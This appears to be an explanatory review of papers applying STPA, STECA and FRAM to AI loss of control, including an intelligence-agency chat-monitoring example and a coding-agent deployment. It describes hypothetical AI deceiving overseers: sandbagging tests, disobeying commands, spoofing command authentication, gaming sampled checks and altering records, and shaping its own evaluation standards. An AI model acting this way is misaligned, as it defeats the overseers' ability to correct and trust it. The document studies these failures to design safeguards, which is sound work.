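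The five authors wrote the paper for the AI Governance Taskforce, a 12-week programme in which small teams produce policy research, according to Ulster University. Arcadia Impact, which runs the programme, says the 2026 round was unpaid and took eight hours a week. If the terms were similar in 2025, the authors had fewer than 500 hours between them, which may be one reason they kept to a single loop. They wanted to give researchers a common way to discuss different loss-of-control scenarios and to help people responsible for a specific system. Mylius advised them on what developers would find useful.

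### A loop with four parts

The controller is human, for instance the staff of a company that provides an AI service. The controlled process is a system that contains an AI. An actuator carries commands from the controller to the process, and a sensor carries information back. The staff might change the model's standing instructions, add safeguards to the interface, replace the model or, in an emergency, shut it down.

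Barrett and colleagues sort the ways of losing control into two types. In type A, the controller sends a harmful command or fails to send a necessary one. In type B, the controller sends the right command but the process doesn't carry it out properly. Type A roughly covers Thomas's first two classes of loss scenario, and type B the other two.

An analyst who uses the table still carries out an ordinary STPA. She looks in her own diagram for loops in which people directly oversee an AI, then uses the table's rows as prompts for identifying loss scenarios. The table has just over 20 rows, all with the same hazard, "System safety constraint X not met", and the analyst fills in X. The authors call the table preliminary and suggest that the safety community could extend it and share tables for other kinds of loop.

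### How each part can fail

The control algorithm is how the controller chooses commands. For a person, it may be a written rule, such as switching off a model that contacts an unknown server, or just habit and judgement. Even a good rule can be too slow. If the AI acts much faster than its overseers, they may learn about a problem only after the harm is done, so they have to act on predictions of what the AI will do. Barrett and colleagues expect such predictions to be poor when the AI is complex as well as fast. If the AI is also working against its overseers, the outcome may depend on which side can observe, decide and act faster.

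In another scenario, the overseers know they should switch the AI off but don't, because they depend on it. The company may need the revenue, essential services may rely on the system, or executives may have staked their reputations on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes how an organisation can keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. The organisation needs another way of doing the work, which it has already practised, because a better off switch wouldn't remove its dependence on the AI.

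Controllers may also lack adequate safety constraints from regulators, because AI develops faster than the rules. The paper cites Arrow's impossibility theorem to explain why governments and companies might fail to agree on constraints. The theorem is that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. This argument is weak, because the theorem rules out a perfect voting rule, not agreement. Countries with very different values have agreed on minimum standards for aircraft, for example.

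The controller's beliefs about the AI, called its process model, can be wrong about the AI's goals. Suppose a company wants a customer-service agent that solves people's problems, but in training it rewards the agent whenever a customer closes a complaint. In every test the two goals lead to the same behaviour. After release, the agent finds that it can also get complaints closed by wearing customers down. AI researchers call this outer misalignment, because the company specified the wrong goal. In inner misalignment, the company rewards the right goal but the AI learns a different one. The AI may also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. In all three cases, the AI does well in tests and the controller wrongly believes that it has the intended goal.

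The process model can also be wrong about the AI's abilities. If the company underestimates them, perhaps because the AI deliberately did badly in tests, its safeguards will suit a weaker system. If the company overestimates them, it may rely on the AI for work the AI can't do. Overestimation doesn't require the AI to have hidden goals, and it could happen with quite a weak AI.

In the controlled process itself, the AI may receive a command and not carry it out. The authors give four possible reasons:

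- The AI understands the system's purpose better than the controller does and finds that the command would defeat it.
- The AI pursues only some of the intended goals and ignores commands that serve the others.
- The AI has the intended goals but ranks them differently.
- The AI has other goals altogether, and obeys only when that doesn't get in their way.

The AI characteristics behind these scenarios include agency, the ability to act independently, and situational awareness, which is information about its own circumstances and its overseers. At first, all four scenarios may look the same to the controller, who has sent a command and seen no effect. But the controller needs to correct the command in the first scenario and may need to shut the AI down in the last.

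Actuators and sensors have some ordinary problems, such as networks that delay or lose messages and software updates that may have to pass through several teams. Barrett and colleagues add a scenario more specific to AI. Before the system obeys a command, it checks that the command comes from the controller. An AI pursuing its own goals might manipulate this check so that the controller appears to be an impostor. An engineer could respond with a shutdown that doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation, such as cutting the power to its servers.

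The authors say they included only causes of particular relevance to AI, but some rows of the table give "human error" as the underlying characteristic, which would apply equally to machines without AI, such as cranes. The rows on misaligned goals and deception are more useful, because an engineer used to conventional machinery might not think of them.

### One row in both directions

The authors print one row twice to show how an analyst can use it. Its contents are as follows:

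| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Phase | Operation |
| Hazard | Safety constraint X not met |
| Control action | Continued operation, or the kill switch |
| Type | Unsafe control action |
| Sub-type | Command missing, or wrong duration |
| Causal factor | Failure of the controller's process model |
| Description | The AI's goals differ from those the designer intended and the controller assumed, and it obeys only when this suits its goals |
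| AI characteristics | Outer misalignment, agency, situational awareness |

Suppose X is "The agent must not send customer records outside the company". Reading from effect to cause, the analyst starts with the records leaving the company and identifies a shutdown as the command that could have prevented it. She then finds that the controller never sent that command, or let the agent run for too long, because it believed that the agent had the company's goals. The last column lists the characteristics of the AI that made this belief false.

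STPA's developers recommend working backwards from a hazard to its causes. An analyst who starts with a hazard only has to follow the causes that lead to it, whereas listing the consequences of "misalignment" could take months. Working backwards also allows for causes that occur at the same time as the hazard rather than before it. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, lists trials of his scenario method in nuclear power, spaceflight and aviation going back to 2016.

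Reading from cause to effect suits someone who regulates AI or designs a safeguard for many systems, because she can start with a characteristic, such as deception, and see where it does damage. She would find one row in which the AI gives the sensors inaccurate information, which calls for independent monitoring, and another in which a company deploys an AI that only appears to comply, which calls for better testing before release. But reversing the columns, as the paper does with its example, adds no information. The regulator would still have to sort all the rows by characteristic to get this benefit.

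The printed row also combines two scenarios. Its type is an unsafe control action, so the controller has failed to press the switch. But its description ends with the AI disobeying commands, which is a type B scenario, where the controller has pressed the switch and nothing has happened. Better evidence about the AI's goals would help in the first scenario, while the second needs a switch that works whatever those goals are. An analyst who copied the row unchanged might provide only one of these.

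### Slow degradation

A control loop can become inadequate long before anyone loses control. In the account Barrett and colleagues take from Leveson, organisations grow complacent when nothing goes wrong, and controllers keep an outdated picture of the process. Each lapse leaves a vulnerability, and eventually some event exposes several at once.

For example, a company might start by having an engineer review every change its coding agent makes. After six months without an incident, it reviews only a tenth of them. The supplier then updates the model, and nobody repeats the original tests. Later, an unusual request leads the agent to delete a database, and the change isn't among those an engineer reviews. Investigators should ask why the company cut the reviews and skipped the tests. Leveson would regard blocking that kind of request as the wrong lesson, because the next trigger will be different.

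The paper warns against treating a period without accidents as proof that safeguards were unnecessary. If an agent has run for 300 days without an accident, the company can only rule out a daily risk above about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This calculation assumes that the agent and its work stayed the same throughout, which is unlikely if the supplier keeps updating the model.

They recommend regular audits and a formal review of every significant change. The results provide weak signals of trouble before control is lost, as does the discovery that nobody has been doing audits. These signals would be especially valuable if the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* is right that loss of control will most likely emerge gradually. However, a company may have good reasons to relax a safeguard, and an audit that only counts the remaining safeguards can't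 distinguish this from complacency. Staged faults would help by showing whether the reduced checks still catch what they should.

### An AI agent that monitors chats

The example used to demonstrate the table is a hypothetical national intelligence agency with legal access to the chat groups of suspected terrorists. An AI agent reads the conversations and flags any in which it detects a bomb plot. A human intelligence officer acts on the flags. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified bomb threat.

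The controllers are human overseers who check samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. They also compare the flags with threats they hear about from other sources. They can update the agent, change the terms that should trigger a flag, or take the agent out of service. The authors identify these unsafe control actions:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Command missing | The overseer fails to withdraw or modify an inadequate agent |
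| Command given | The overseer updates the agent unnecessarily, which may cause errors elsewhere |
| Wrong time or order | The overseer withdraws or modifies an inadequate agent too late |
| Wrong duration | The overseer believes that a withdrawn agent is safe and puts it back into service |

The last entry covers the premature restart that was missing from Mylius's table, but its wording includes a cause, the overseer's belief. "The overseer returns the agent to service before anyone has corrected the fault" would be better. "Inadequate" is also vague. A designer would know what to detect if the entry said "while the agent is missing bomb plots" instead.

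Suppose, for the first entry, that the overseers don't withdraw an agent that is missing plots. One prompt in the table concerns an AI that gives the sensors inaccurate information. In the corresponding scenario, the agent knows enough about the sampling method to predict which conversations the overseers will check. It flags those correctly and ignores its instructions in the others. The overseers see good results and leave it running, and a bomb goes off. In a variant, the agent alters the text of a conversation so that its decision looks correct.

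Barrett and colleagues describe the scenarios without deriving requirements from them, but requirements follow fairly easily. The overseers must choose their samples by a method the agent has no access to, and must get the conversations directly from the messaging company. It is harder to say whether STPA can represent a deceptive AI in general, but this scenario is specific enough for an engineer to act on.

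Sampling would be a weak check even if the agent were honest. If one conversation in 100,000 concerned a bomb plot and the agent missed all of them, an overseer who read 1,000 unflagged conversations would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. The comparison with other sources avoids this problem, but it reveals a missed plot only if someone else has discovered it. The agency could also insert invented plots into the conversations and count how many the agent flags, if the agent can't tell them from real ones.

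In a less sinister scenario, the overseer orders the agent to flag every conversation that contains a certain term. The agent learns that this would produce more false alarms than the officers could handle, so it rightly disobeys. The overseer notices the missing flags and imposes the change. This correction creates the danger, because it makes the officers more likely to miss a real plot.

Whether the agency has lost control in this case depends on the definition. Under the EU's definition it may have, because it can't reliably direct the agent. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their view, people can lose control at a low level and keep it at a higher one, so the agency might still be in control if it keeps finding the bombs. But it would be relying on the agent's judgement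 without knowing it. It would be sensible to require the agent to report any instruction it hasn't followed and why, so that the overseer can reconsider the order.

Other scenarios are simpler. A new list of terms may take weeks to approve and install, while the terrorists are already using different code words. Or the developers may have trained the agent to value privacy so highly that it stops flagging conversations when a flag would identify the people in them.

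The choice of losses is the weakest part of the example. The only numbered loss is a bombing. Yet the overseers are also supposed to keep false alarms within limits, and one entry in the detailed results mentions people affected by them. An innocent person whom the agency investigates because of a joke would probably consider that a loss. If the example had also listed wrongful suspicion as a loss, "The overseer adds a trigger term that is common in ordinary conversation" would have been an unsafe control action in its own right.

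The authors report that their framework was straightforward to apply and that many of the general rows fitted the case. This is limited evidence for the table, because they wrote both the table and the example, and chose an example with the right kind of loop. Like Mylius, they did not compare their approach with another, such as an STPA done without the table.

### What the paper excludes

The table covers only the operating phase, not design or training. It leaves out AI systems that improve themselves, loops in which an AI or other automated program acts as the controller or assists it, and malicious people. It also leaves out interactions between AI agents, including collusion. Managers and regulators appear only as the source of the controller's safety constraints. The authors say that the framework doesn't address alignment as such, and that whether it applies to AGI or superintelligence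 is an open question on which there can be no evidence yet.

Misaligned goals nevertheless appear throughout the table, as a condition the controller may have to cope with. Preventing them is left to other work. This is a reasonable division, but it means that some causes have no remedy inside the control loop. For example, the agent that puts privacy before bomb threats got its priorities in training, and the overseers can only detect the problem and withdraw the agent.

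The table's limit to the operating phase is a more serious drawback now than when the paper appeared. The agents that breached Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were under evaluation, so the table doesn't formally cover them, although many of its prompts would have been relevant. Co-author Sean Fillingham later worked with Carlucci and colleagues to study AI agents inside a developer.

### The comparison with organisations

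Barrett and colleagues argue that STPA, though designed for systems such as aircraft and power plants, can handle a controlled process that is cleverer than its controller, because analysts have already used it on such systems. For example, a chief executive uses a hierarchy to control an organisation of thousands that has far more knowledge and reasoning power than the executive does. They add that people and AIs are alike in some ways, since both are "grown", depend on large neural networks that are hard to inspect, and may deceive.

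They also concede that AI may differ in its speed, in how hard it pursues an objective, and in how far it can scale up deception. Speed alone may invalidate the comparison. Clark (2025), in the newsletter *Import AI 435*, describes a thought experiment by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, in which an executive runs at one-fiftieth of her company's speed. While she sleeps for eight hours, almost 17 days pass at the company. Even loyal staff would find this unworkable and would develop procedures for getting things done without her. Clark, who works at Anthropic, finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

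Another problem with the organisation argument concerns why executives can control companies at all. Chin and colleagues use the example of a delivery company that sets routes for its drivers. The company stays in control only if the drivers' goals fit its own, such as arriving on time with the right parcels. This agreement between goals is one of their four requirements for control, along with the ability to set and change goals, a working control loop, and enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs the plan.

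An executive doesn't have to outthink thousands of hostile people, because most employees want their wages, accept the company's authority and would report a colleague who was stealing. When an employee's goals differ badly from the company's, the hierarchy can fail. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 because a trader in Singapore hid enormous losses, partly by running the office that recorded his trades. An STPA would probably have revealed that flaw, since he controlled the feedback about himself. But the bank was normally safe because most of its traders didn't want to exploit such flaws, and a company can't assume this about an AI whose goals it doesn't know. The comparison therefore relies on alignment, which the framework sets aside.

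An executive also gets much of her capacity from other people, such as managers and auditors, who think as fast as the staff they supervise. The nearest equivalent for a fast AI is a set of automated monitors, which the simple loop also excludes. The comparison shows that STPA can describe a controller who understands less than the thing she controls, but it gives little reason to expect that a human would succeed in controlling a superintelligent AI.

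AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* records a related reply to pessimists, that people already own software far better than them at many tasks and it hasn't disempowered them. This is true and shows that superior ability alone doesn't remove control. But a route planner that outperforms any human driver doesn't choose its destination, so the reply is weakest for the agents in the table's most worrying rows.

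### Whether to model an uncontrollable system

Barrett and colleagues argue that even if a superintelligent AI is impossible to control, drawing a control structure for it could show its designers that it is uncontrollable and that they therefore shouldn't build it.

STPA can support a conclusion like this for a particular design. For example, Mylius's blue team can't prevent a theft that takes less time than a shutdown, however well everyone performs. Designers can discover such a mismatch before they build anything.

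The system may still be controllable, because the designers could have software cut off the agent's access automatically, or never give it access. To show that nobody can control the system, an analyst would have to rule out every alternative arrangement, which an analysis of one diagram can't do. Clark summarises Aguirre's more general claim as the view that differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought make control of a superintelligence impossible or meaningless. An STPA could illustrate that claim, but the evidence for it would have to come from elsewhere.

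The analysis can also give false reassurance. The diagram of an uncontrollable AI has the same boxes and arrows as the diagram of a controllable one, including an arrow for the off switch. The analyst finds the difference only if she knows, or at least assumes, that the AI can disable the switch or deceive the person who would use it. She can test these assumptions on existing systems, but for a superintelligence she has to guess, and if her guess is optimistic, everything in the diagram will appear to work.

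The argument also fits poorly with the paper's stated scope. The paper states that its framework addresses how to reason about control if more capable systems exist, not whether anyone should train or deploy them. Even a convincing finding that a design is uncontrollable would have to reach an executive or regulator with the authority to cancel it, and both are outside the loop the paper analyses.

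## Three methods applied to one coding-agent deployment

Barrett and colleagues left executives and regulators outside their control loop. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues included some of them in an analysis for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They imagined an AI company whose engineers use a coding agent to change the company's own software, and they applied three methods to it. They used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to check what AI companies have published for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback. They used STPA to look for unsafe commands, and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to consider how normal variation in everyday work could combine into a bad outcome.

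### The company and its losses

Carlucci and colleagues say a company has lost control when its staff "can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" the changes an AI makes to code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment, in time to prevent serious harm to the company or society. Ordinary bugs, poor management and routine security failures count only if they plausibly contribute to that state.

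Unlike the EU's definition, this one covers auditing and reversing an agent's changes. Under this definition, a company that can switch off its agent but can't tell which of its changes are still in use has lost control. The definition also has a time limit, so a deleted file that users restore within minutes doesn't count as a loss of control. Engineers can apply this limit by comparing how long a change takes to detect and undo with how long it takes to do damage.

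The company is a composite. Its features come from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, from legislation, and from research on AI control. Carlucci and colleagues assume that it has these safeguards:

- limits on outgoing data, and a rule that several people must approve access to the most sensitive resources
- an AI monitor that reads the agent's sessions, programs that filter its alerts, and staff who examine a few cases in depth
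- human review of the agent's code before it joins the shared codebase, and human approval for commands that aren't on an approved list
- restricted environments, called sandboxes, for at least some agents
- channels for reporting worrying behaviour, a team that investigates incidents, and oversight by executives and the board

They then ask what could still go wrong, without assuming that the safeguards are perfect. The company's security isn't designed to stop hostile states or sophisticated insiders, and the agent can read the documentation and code of its own safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have documented cases of agents getting around restrictions.

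Some of the composite company's figures come from different developers. OpenAI reported that it monitors about 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic and that human review follows after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic reported that its staff review roughly 30 summaries a week. A mismatch between these figures in the composite may not exist at either real company. Carlucci and colleagues therefore present their results as an illustration of the methods and make no claims about any particular developer.

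They list six losses, all to the company: intellectual property, ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over internal infrastructure or code. They concentrate on intellectual property and control. Because they count losing control as a loss in its own right, they don't have to trace what happens after control is lost. This is the less common of the two approaches that Barrett and colleagues described.

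Mass death and the loss of human control over the planet are therefore missing from the list. Carlucci and colleagues concede that the company's point of view "appears to understate the stakes", but argue that these would be losses to society, a higher-level stakeholder, and that including them would blur the system boundary.

In STPA, the system boundary limits which states count as hazards, but the resulting harm may fall outside it, so the boundary doesn't require leaving out societal losses. Thomas's losses for a car include damage to objects that aren't part of the car, and a chemical company would surely list deaths in the nearest town. A better reason for the omission is practical. To get from a stolen model to a death, an analyst has to describe the thief and what the thief does with the model, and the companies' documents contain nothing about that. But without societal losses, a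 theft counts the same whether a competitor copies a product or criminals use the model in an attack.

### STECA and the missing controllers

*Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (Fleming, 2015), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, introduced STECA for early-stage projects, when engineers don't yet have the design detail that STPA needs. They usually do have a concept of operations, a plain-language description of who will do what in the planned system. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) explains how to analyze one. For each passage, the analyst identifies who or what is acting and whether it serves as a controller, an actuator, a sensor or the controlled process. The analyst then combines these answers into a control structure.

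The analyst checks whether somebody is responsible for each safety constraint and whether any other goal conflicts with it. She also checks whether each controller has a proper goal, feedback and a way to act, and whether two controllers could give inconsistent commands.

Fleming and Leveson tried this on an American plan for aircraft to follow computed paths through space and time. Air traffic controllers would have to keep aircraft apart and on their paths. These goals conflict if an aircraft that has strayed can return to its path only by flying too close to another. So Fleming and Leveson derived a requirement that separation always take priority. An earlier hazard analysis of the same plan had attributed a controller's mistake to "Human error", which doesn't help a designer.

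AI companies don't publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one and analysed it in two passes. In the first pass, they used only the companies' own safety documents and enacted law. They marked each part of the control structure as explicit, implied or absent, and recorded gaps in governance without guessing how to fill them. They made an exception for practices so common that nobody would assume they were absent just because the documents didn't mention them. This pass also produced requirements that the described arrangement must meet to be coherent.

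In the second pass, they compared these requirements with outside evidence, such as whistleblowers' accounts, investigative journalism and research on how AI companies operate. They marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown, and treated the unknowns as things the company should disclose.

The resulting control structure has 21 rows, each listing a controller, a command, the controlled process and the feedback the controller receives. The 15 controllers are five AI programs, four pieces of infrastructure and six human roles. Carlucci and colleagues derived about 50 items on completeness or consistency from these rows. The companies describe monitoring and code review in some detail, so the questions there are mostly about quantity, such as whether a 30-minute delay is short enough. They say much less about who sets policy and who coordinates the controllers.

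Four duties have no named owner:

| Duty | Controller in public sources | Feedback in public sources |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use | None | None |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and report on it | None | None |
| Pause, restrict or reroute use of the model if confidence in it drops | None | None |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | None | The incident itself |

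California law requires both the assessments and the incident reports. Carlucci and colleagues consider the gap in the assessments particularly important because they expect outsiders to be able to verify legal obligations. The public has little opportunity to do so under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, because developers submit summaries of these assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services and public-records law exempts them from disclosure. The summaries are due every three months, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that a developer may set "another reasonable schedule".

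Public sources describe four mechanisms that enforce policies on the agent: access controls, the list of approved commands, automated tests for security-relevant code, and sandboxes. They don't identify who writes those policies. The reviewers who might notice a problem look at one change at a time, so many individually reasonable exceptions could add up to more access than anyone would have approved in a single decision.

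Carlucci and colleagues also find an asymmetry in authority over deployment. They find that an executive-level safety officer may let staff use a model temporarily before its audit is complete, but that no one is named who may reduce a deployment's scope. In another row of their table, however, the same officer makes "scaling decisions", which include restricting deployment. The officer can therefore set narrower limits as part of planning, but it remains unclear who can do so in an emergency. Neither of the officer's rows lists any feedback, so even an officer with full authority might learn about a problem too late to act.

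STECA was designed for systems that had not been built, where a controller missing from the description is also missing from the plan. An AI company is already operating, and it may have assigned each of these duties without publishing who is responsible. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this. Their results are good evidence of what outsiders can verify but weak evidence of how the companies work. The second pass could have narrowed that gap, but they published neither a count of its verdicts nor a list of the 50 individual items, so readers can't see how often outside evidence confirmed or contradicted a requirement.

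### Eight hazards and 22 unsafe control actions

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues identified eight hazards:

| Hazard | System state |
|---|---|
| H-1 | The agent has more permissions than its task requires |
| H-2 | The company integrates the agent's output without effective independent verification |
| H-3 | Automated programs alone filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a person |
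| H-4 | Safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy |
| H-5 | The agent has a task outside the conditions for which the company validated it |
| H-6 | The agent acts faster than its overseers can detect and intervene |
| H-7 | The agent influences the tests, monitors or training data that the company uses to evaluate it |
| H-8 | Dependencies prevent the company from safely reversing changes or shutting the agent down |

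These hazards follow the handbook more closely than the ones Mylius published, each of which was something the agent did. Most of these describe a state of the whole system, and H-2 can occur whether the agent is malicious, mistaken or working perfectly. H-5 is close to Khlaaf's complaint that general-purpose models have no operational envelope, and the corresponding safety constraint requires the company to define and enforce one.

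Each hazard has three constraints. The company must prevent the hazard, detect and correct it if it occurs, and recover if it has already caused losses. For H-8, recovery means stopping the agent by another route, such as cutting its network connection, and then removing the dependency before using the agent again.

The imagined company may already be in one of these hazardous states. Its monitoring programs discard most alerts and summarise the rest before anyone reads them, which is close to H-3. The constraint requires that people have access to unfiltered data. If staff open the original records only when a program flags them, they will still miss whatever the program missed, so they also need to review a random sample of the records.

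The constraint for H-6 needs rewording because it requires the time for detection and intervention to be "shorter than the AI system's operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed. Engineers could test a constraint such as "The company must be able to detect and stop a safety-relevant action before its effects become irreversible". A 30-minute delay would break this constraint for some actions but not others.

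The control structure has only three controllers. A safety and security oversight team and a software engineer both direct the coding agent, and the agent in turn changes the codebase. Because the agent is also a controller, its actions get the same examination as the commands people give it. The seven control actions have 22 unsafe forms:

| Controller | Control action | Missing | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
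|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Shut down the agent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Engineer | Send instructions by chat | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Engineer | Change the agent's permissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Oversight team | Shut down the agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Oversight team | Replace its output with a trusted model's | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent | Write code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent | Run system commands | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
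| Total | | 7 | 7 | 8 | 0 |

The entries for the agent's actions include writing code after the engineer has cancelled the task, and those for the engineer include leaving the agent with more permissions than its task needs.

The last column is empty. That makes sense for shutting down an agent, which takes a single command, but replacing its output with a trusted model's can go on for days, and the oversight team might stop before anyone has corrected the fault. The table also has no entry for replacing the output too late, after other programs have used it. The analysis doesn't include a command to restart an agent or to shut down every copy at once.

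### The shutdown that comes too late

Carlucci and colleagues show how STPA leads to causes through one entry, in which the oversight team shuts the agent down too late, after it has produced dangerous output. The main text gives two loss scenarios. In the first, the team correctly sees that it must act, but the company's decision process takes too long. In the second, the warning is delayed or lost on its way to the team. The full list links two more scenarios to the same entry, one in which the warning is buried in routine data and one in which automated systems have already picked up the harmful output.

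Suppose the agent mistakenly removes a security check from a program that many of the company's services use. The monitor flags the change, but an analyst doesn't read the alert for half an hour, or longer if hundreds of false alarms are ahead of it. The analyst recognises the danger and asks a manager, who is in a meeting, for permission to shut the agent down. By the time permission arrives, the company's software has installed the change everywhere, and shutting down the agent won't restore the check.

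These causes need different remedies. Letting the analyst act without permission removes the procedural delay, but doesn't help if the alert is still in a queue. Holding every change until the monitor has assessed it would address several of the causes at once, because even a late warning would arrive before the change took effect. However, this would also delay the vast majority of changes, which are harmless.

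The imagined company's monitoring makes the problem worse. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe systems that review a session after it has finished. A shutdown prompted by such a review can't stop the session that caused the alarm, although it might prevent another one. For that session, the company needs either a way to reverse the changes or a program that blocks dangerous actions as they happen. The assumed safeguards include such a program, but only for the most autonomous uses.

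The study links this late shutdown to H-1, H-2 and H-4 but not to H-6, even though H-6 describes it almost exactly. H-4 is a poor fit, because acting late doesn't make the safeguards unsuitable for the model. If anything, the unsuitable safeguards explain the delay. A company that used these links to find every route to H-6 would miss the late shutdown.

It would also miss commercial pressure, which Mylius found to be the cause of a late shutdown. The list does include a scenario in which a controller knows the safe action but would lose something by taking it. That scenario applies to an engineer who shuts the agent down too late and to an oversight team that never shuts it down, but not to an oversight team that shuts it down late.

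### Loss scenarios from a language model

Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate causes for each of the 22 unsafe control actions in each of Thomas's four classes. The model produced about 250 scenarios for these 88 combinations, or roughly three for each. The researchers report that the scenarios were "independently verified" but don't describe the check or say how many scenarios failed it.

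The scenarios were too specific for such a simple control structure, so a separate instance of the language model grouped them into broader types. The text refers to about 30 types, but the table lists 35. Of those 35, ten involve a wrong decision despite correct feedback, nine involve bad feedback, seven involve a command that doesn't arrive correctly, and nine involve a process that doesn't respond correctly.

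Some scenarios would be easy to overlook. After a safety failure, for instance, a team may become so quick to intervene that it shuts down an agent that is working normally. An unnecessary shutdown can make staff less willing to cooperate with the next one. In another scenario, programs that the agent started keep running after the agent has stopped.

The table gives thin coverage to writing code with vulnerabilities or backdoors, the action that matters most if the agent is misaligned. It links this action to only one type of scenario, in which a controller trusts a process too much because of its past performance. Here the controller is the agent, so the scenario describes an agent that trusts the codebase too much. A more obvious cause would be an agent whose goals differ from its developers' goals. The nearest type is an agent whose training leads it to put finishing a task above obeying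 an order to stop, but the table links that type only to actions at the wrong time. The rows on misaligned goals in Barrett and colleagues' table would have prompted an analyst to look further.

The researchers warn that a language model can skew which scenarios people consider, and they call the results candidates. This caution seems right, and it applies to the grouping as well as to the original 250. A company repeating the exercise should keep the full list, because a rare but important cause can disappear when a program merges it with more familiar ones.

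### FRAM and the variation in ordinary work

FRAM starts from how people get work done, whereas STECA and STPA start from what a control structure should do. *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018) says that work succeeds and fails for much the same reasons. People rarely have all the time, information or equipment they need, so they make approximate adjustments. Usually this does no harm, but occasionally several adjustments coincide and reinforce one another, much as small pushes at the right moments make a swing go higher. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance.

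The analyst first lists the functions, the things that somebody or something has to do. Each function has up to six aspects: input, output, precondition, resources, control and time. In Hollnagel's teaching example, making a cup of instant noodles, reading the lid is a function. Its output, the instruction on how far to fill the cup, controls the function of pouring in the water. The analyst traces such links and considers how each output might vary in timing or precision. Even a usable output can force the next person to adjust.

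Carlucci and colleagues model six functions:

| Function | Who or what performs it | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software with the agent | Developer | Task instructions, approvals, proposed changes |
| Generate and run code | Agent | Code, an explanation of the code, activity logs |
| Integrate changes | Automated tests, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer | Code in use |
| Monitor the agent | Monitoring programs and analysts | A risk score |
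| Provide infrastructure | Platform engineers | Computing power, access, logging |
| Set policies and permissions | Safety team, leadership and security staff | Instructions to the agent, permissions, review rules, alert thresholds |

The first four are foreground functions, whose variation the analyst studies. Infrastructure and policy are background functions, which the analyst assumes stay constant during a coding task.

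The reviewer's decision at integration depends on the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules and the monitor's risk score. But the risk score may arrive after the reviewer has approved the change. Carlucci and colleagues asked what would happen if several of these inputs were barely acceptable at the same time, and found four patterns.

#### Correlated drift

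Policies control all four foreground functions, so loosening the policies weakens every safeguard. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the number of changes grows. Each of these steps is reasonable, and staff take all of them under the same pressures, such as the demand for productivity and fatigue from false alarms.

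If three independent checks each miss 10 per cent of dangerous changes, one dangerous change in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check's miss rate rises to 30 per cent, 27 in 1,000 get through. If the checks also come to miss the same changes, the number rises to 300. Auditing each check separately would reveal the higher miss rate but not the overlap, which has a far larger effect.

Barrett and colleagues had already described safeguards that erode when nothing goes wrong. The correlation is the useful addition, but the FRAM model doesn't quite produce it. Background functions stay constant, but this pattern requires policy to change, so Carlucci and colleagues treat policy as a foreground function here. Hollnagel permits that but says the analyst must then expand the model to include what acts on the function. Carlucci and colleagues list only the function's outputs, so the model omits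 the pressures that cause the drift. It also omits whoever maintains the policies, a gap that also appeared in the STECA analysis of the public documents.

#### A new model with old safeguards

When the company upgrades the model, the agent's behaviour can change overnight while the monitors are still tuned to the old model. Staff may get the new model before testing is finished. Rismani and colleagues had already described safeguards that no longer suit a changed model, and H-4 covers the same state. It is also debatable whether this is resonance, because one function changes a great deal while the others stay the same. The company should still repeat its checks on the monitors before it switches models, rather than wait for the next scheduled review.

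#### A codebase the agent has shaped

Once reviewers accept the agent's code, it becomes part of what the agent reads before writing more, and part of what people and tests accept as normal. Suppose the agent tends to omit a certain check on incoming data. After a year, much of the codebase lacks the check, the agent's tests don't cover it, and a reviewer who compares a new change with the surrounding code sees nothing unusual. The agent has influenced the standard for judging its own work (H-7), though no one intended this.

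FRAM is at its most useful here because the finding depends on following a loop through three functions. Someone examining individual commands could easily miss it, since each approval may be reasonable when the reviewer gives it. A company could check for the effect by keeping a set of tests that the agent has never written or edited, and seeing whether the agent's newer code fails them more often.

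#### Reviews that begin with the agent's explanation

The agent submits its code with an explanation, which the reviewer reads before or alongside the code. Carlucci and colleagues argue that the reviewer then checks whether the code does what the agent says, instead of forming an independent view of whether it is safe. They say this affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. This is plausible, but they cite no experiment on code reviewers. The company could run one by planting defects in changes and withholding the explanation from half the reviewers until they had recorded their own assessment. If those reviewers found more defects, the company could easily adopt the same order for all reviews.

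#### Discarded patterns and the limits of public documents

Carlucci and colleagues discarded two other patterns. In one, information left the company through side effects of the agent's work, which was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards. The other, decay of the software behind the safeguards, turned out to be an ordinary software maintenance problem. Reporting the discarded patterns makes the four remaining ones more credible because it shows that the researchers were willing to reject results.

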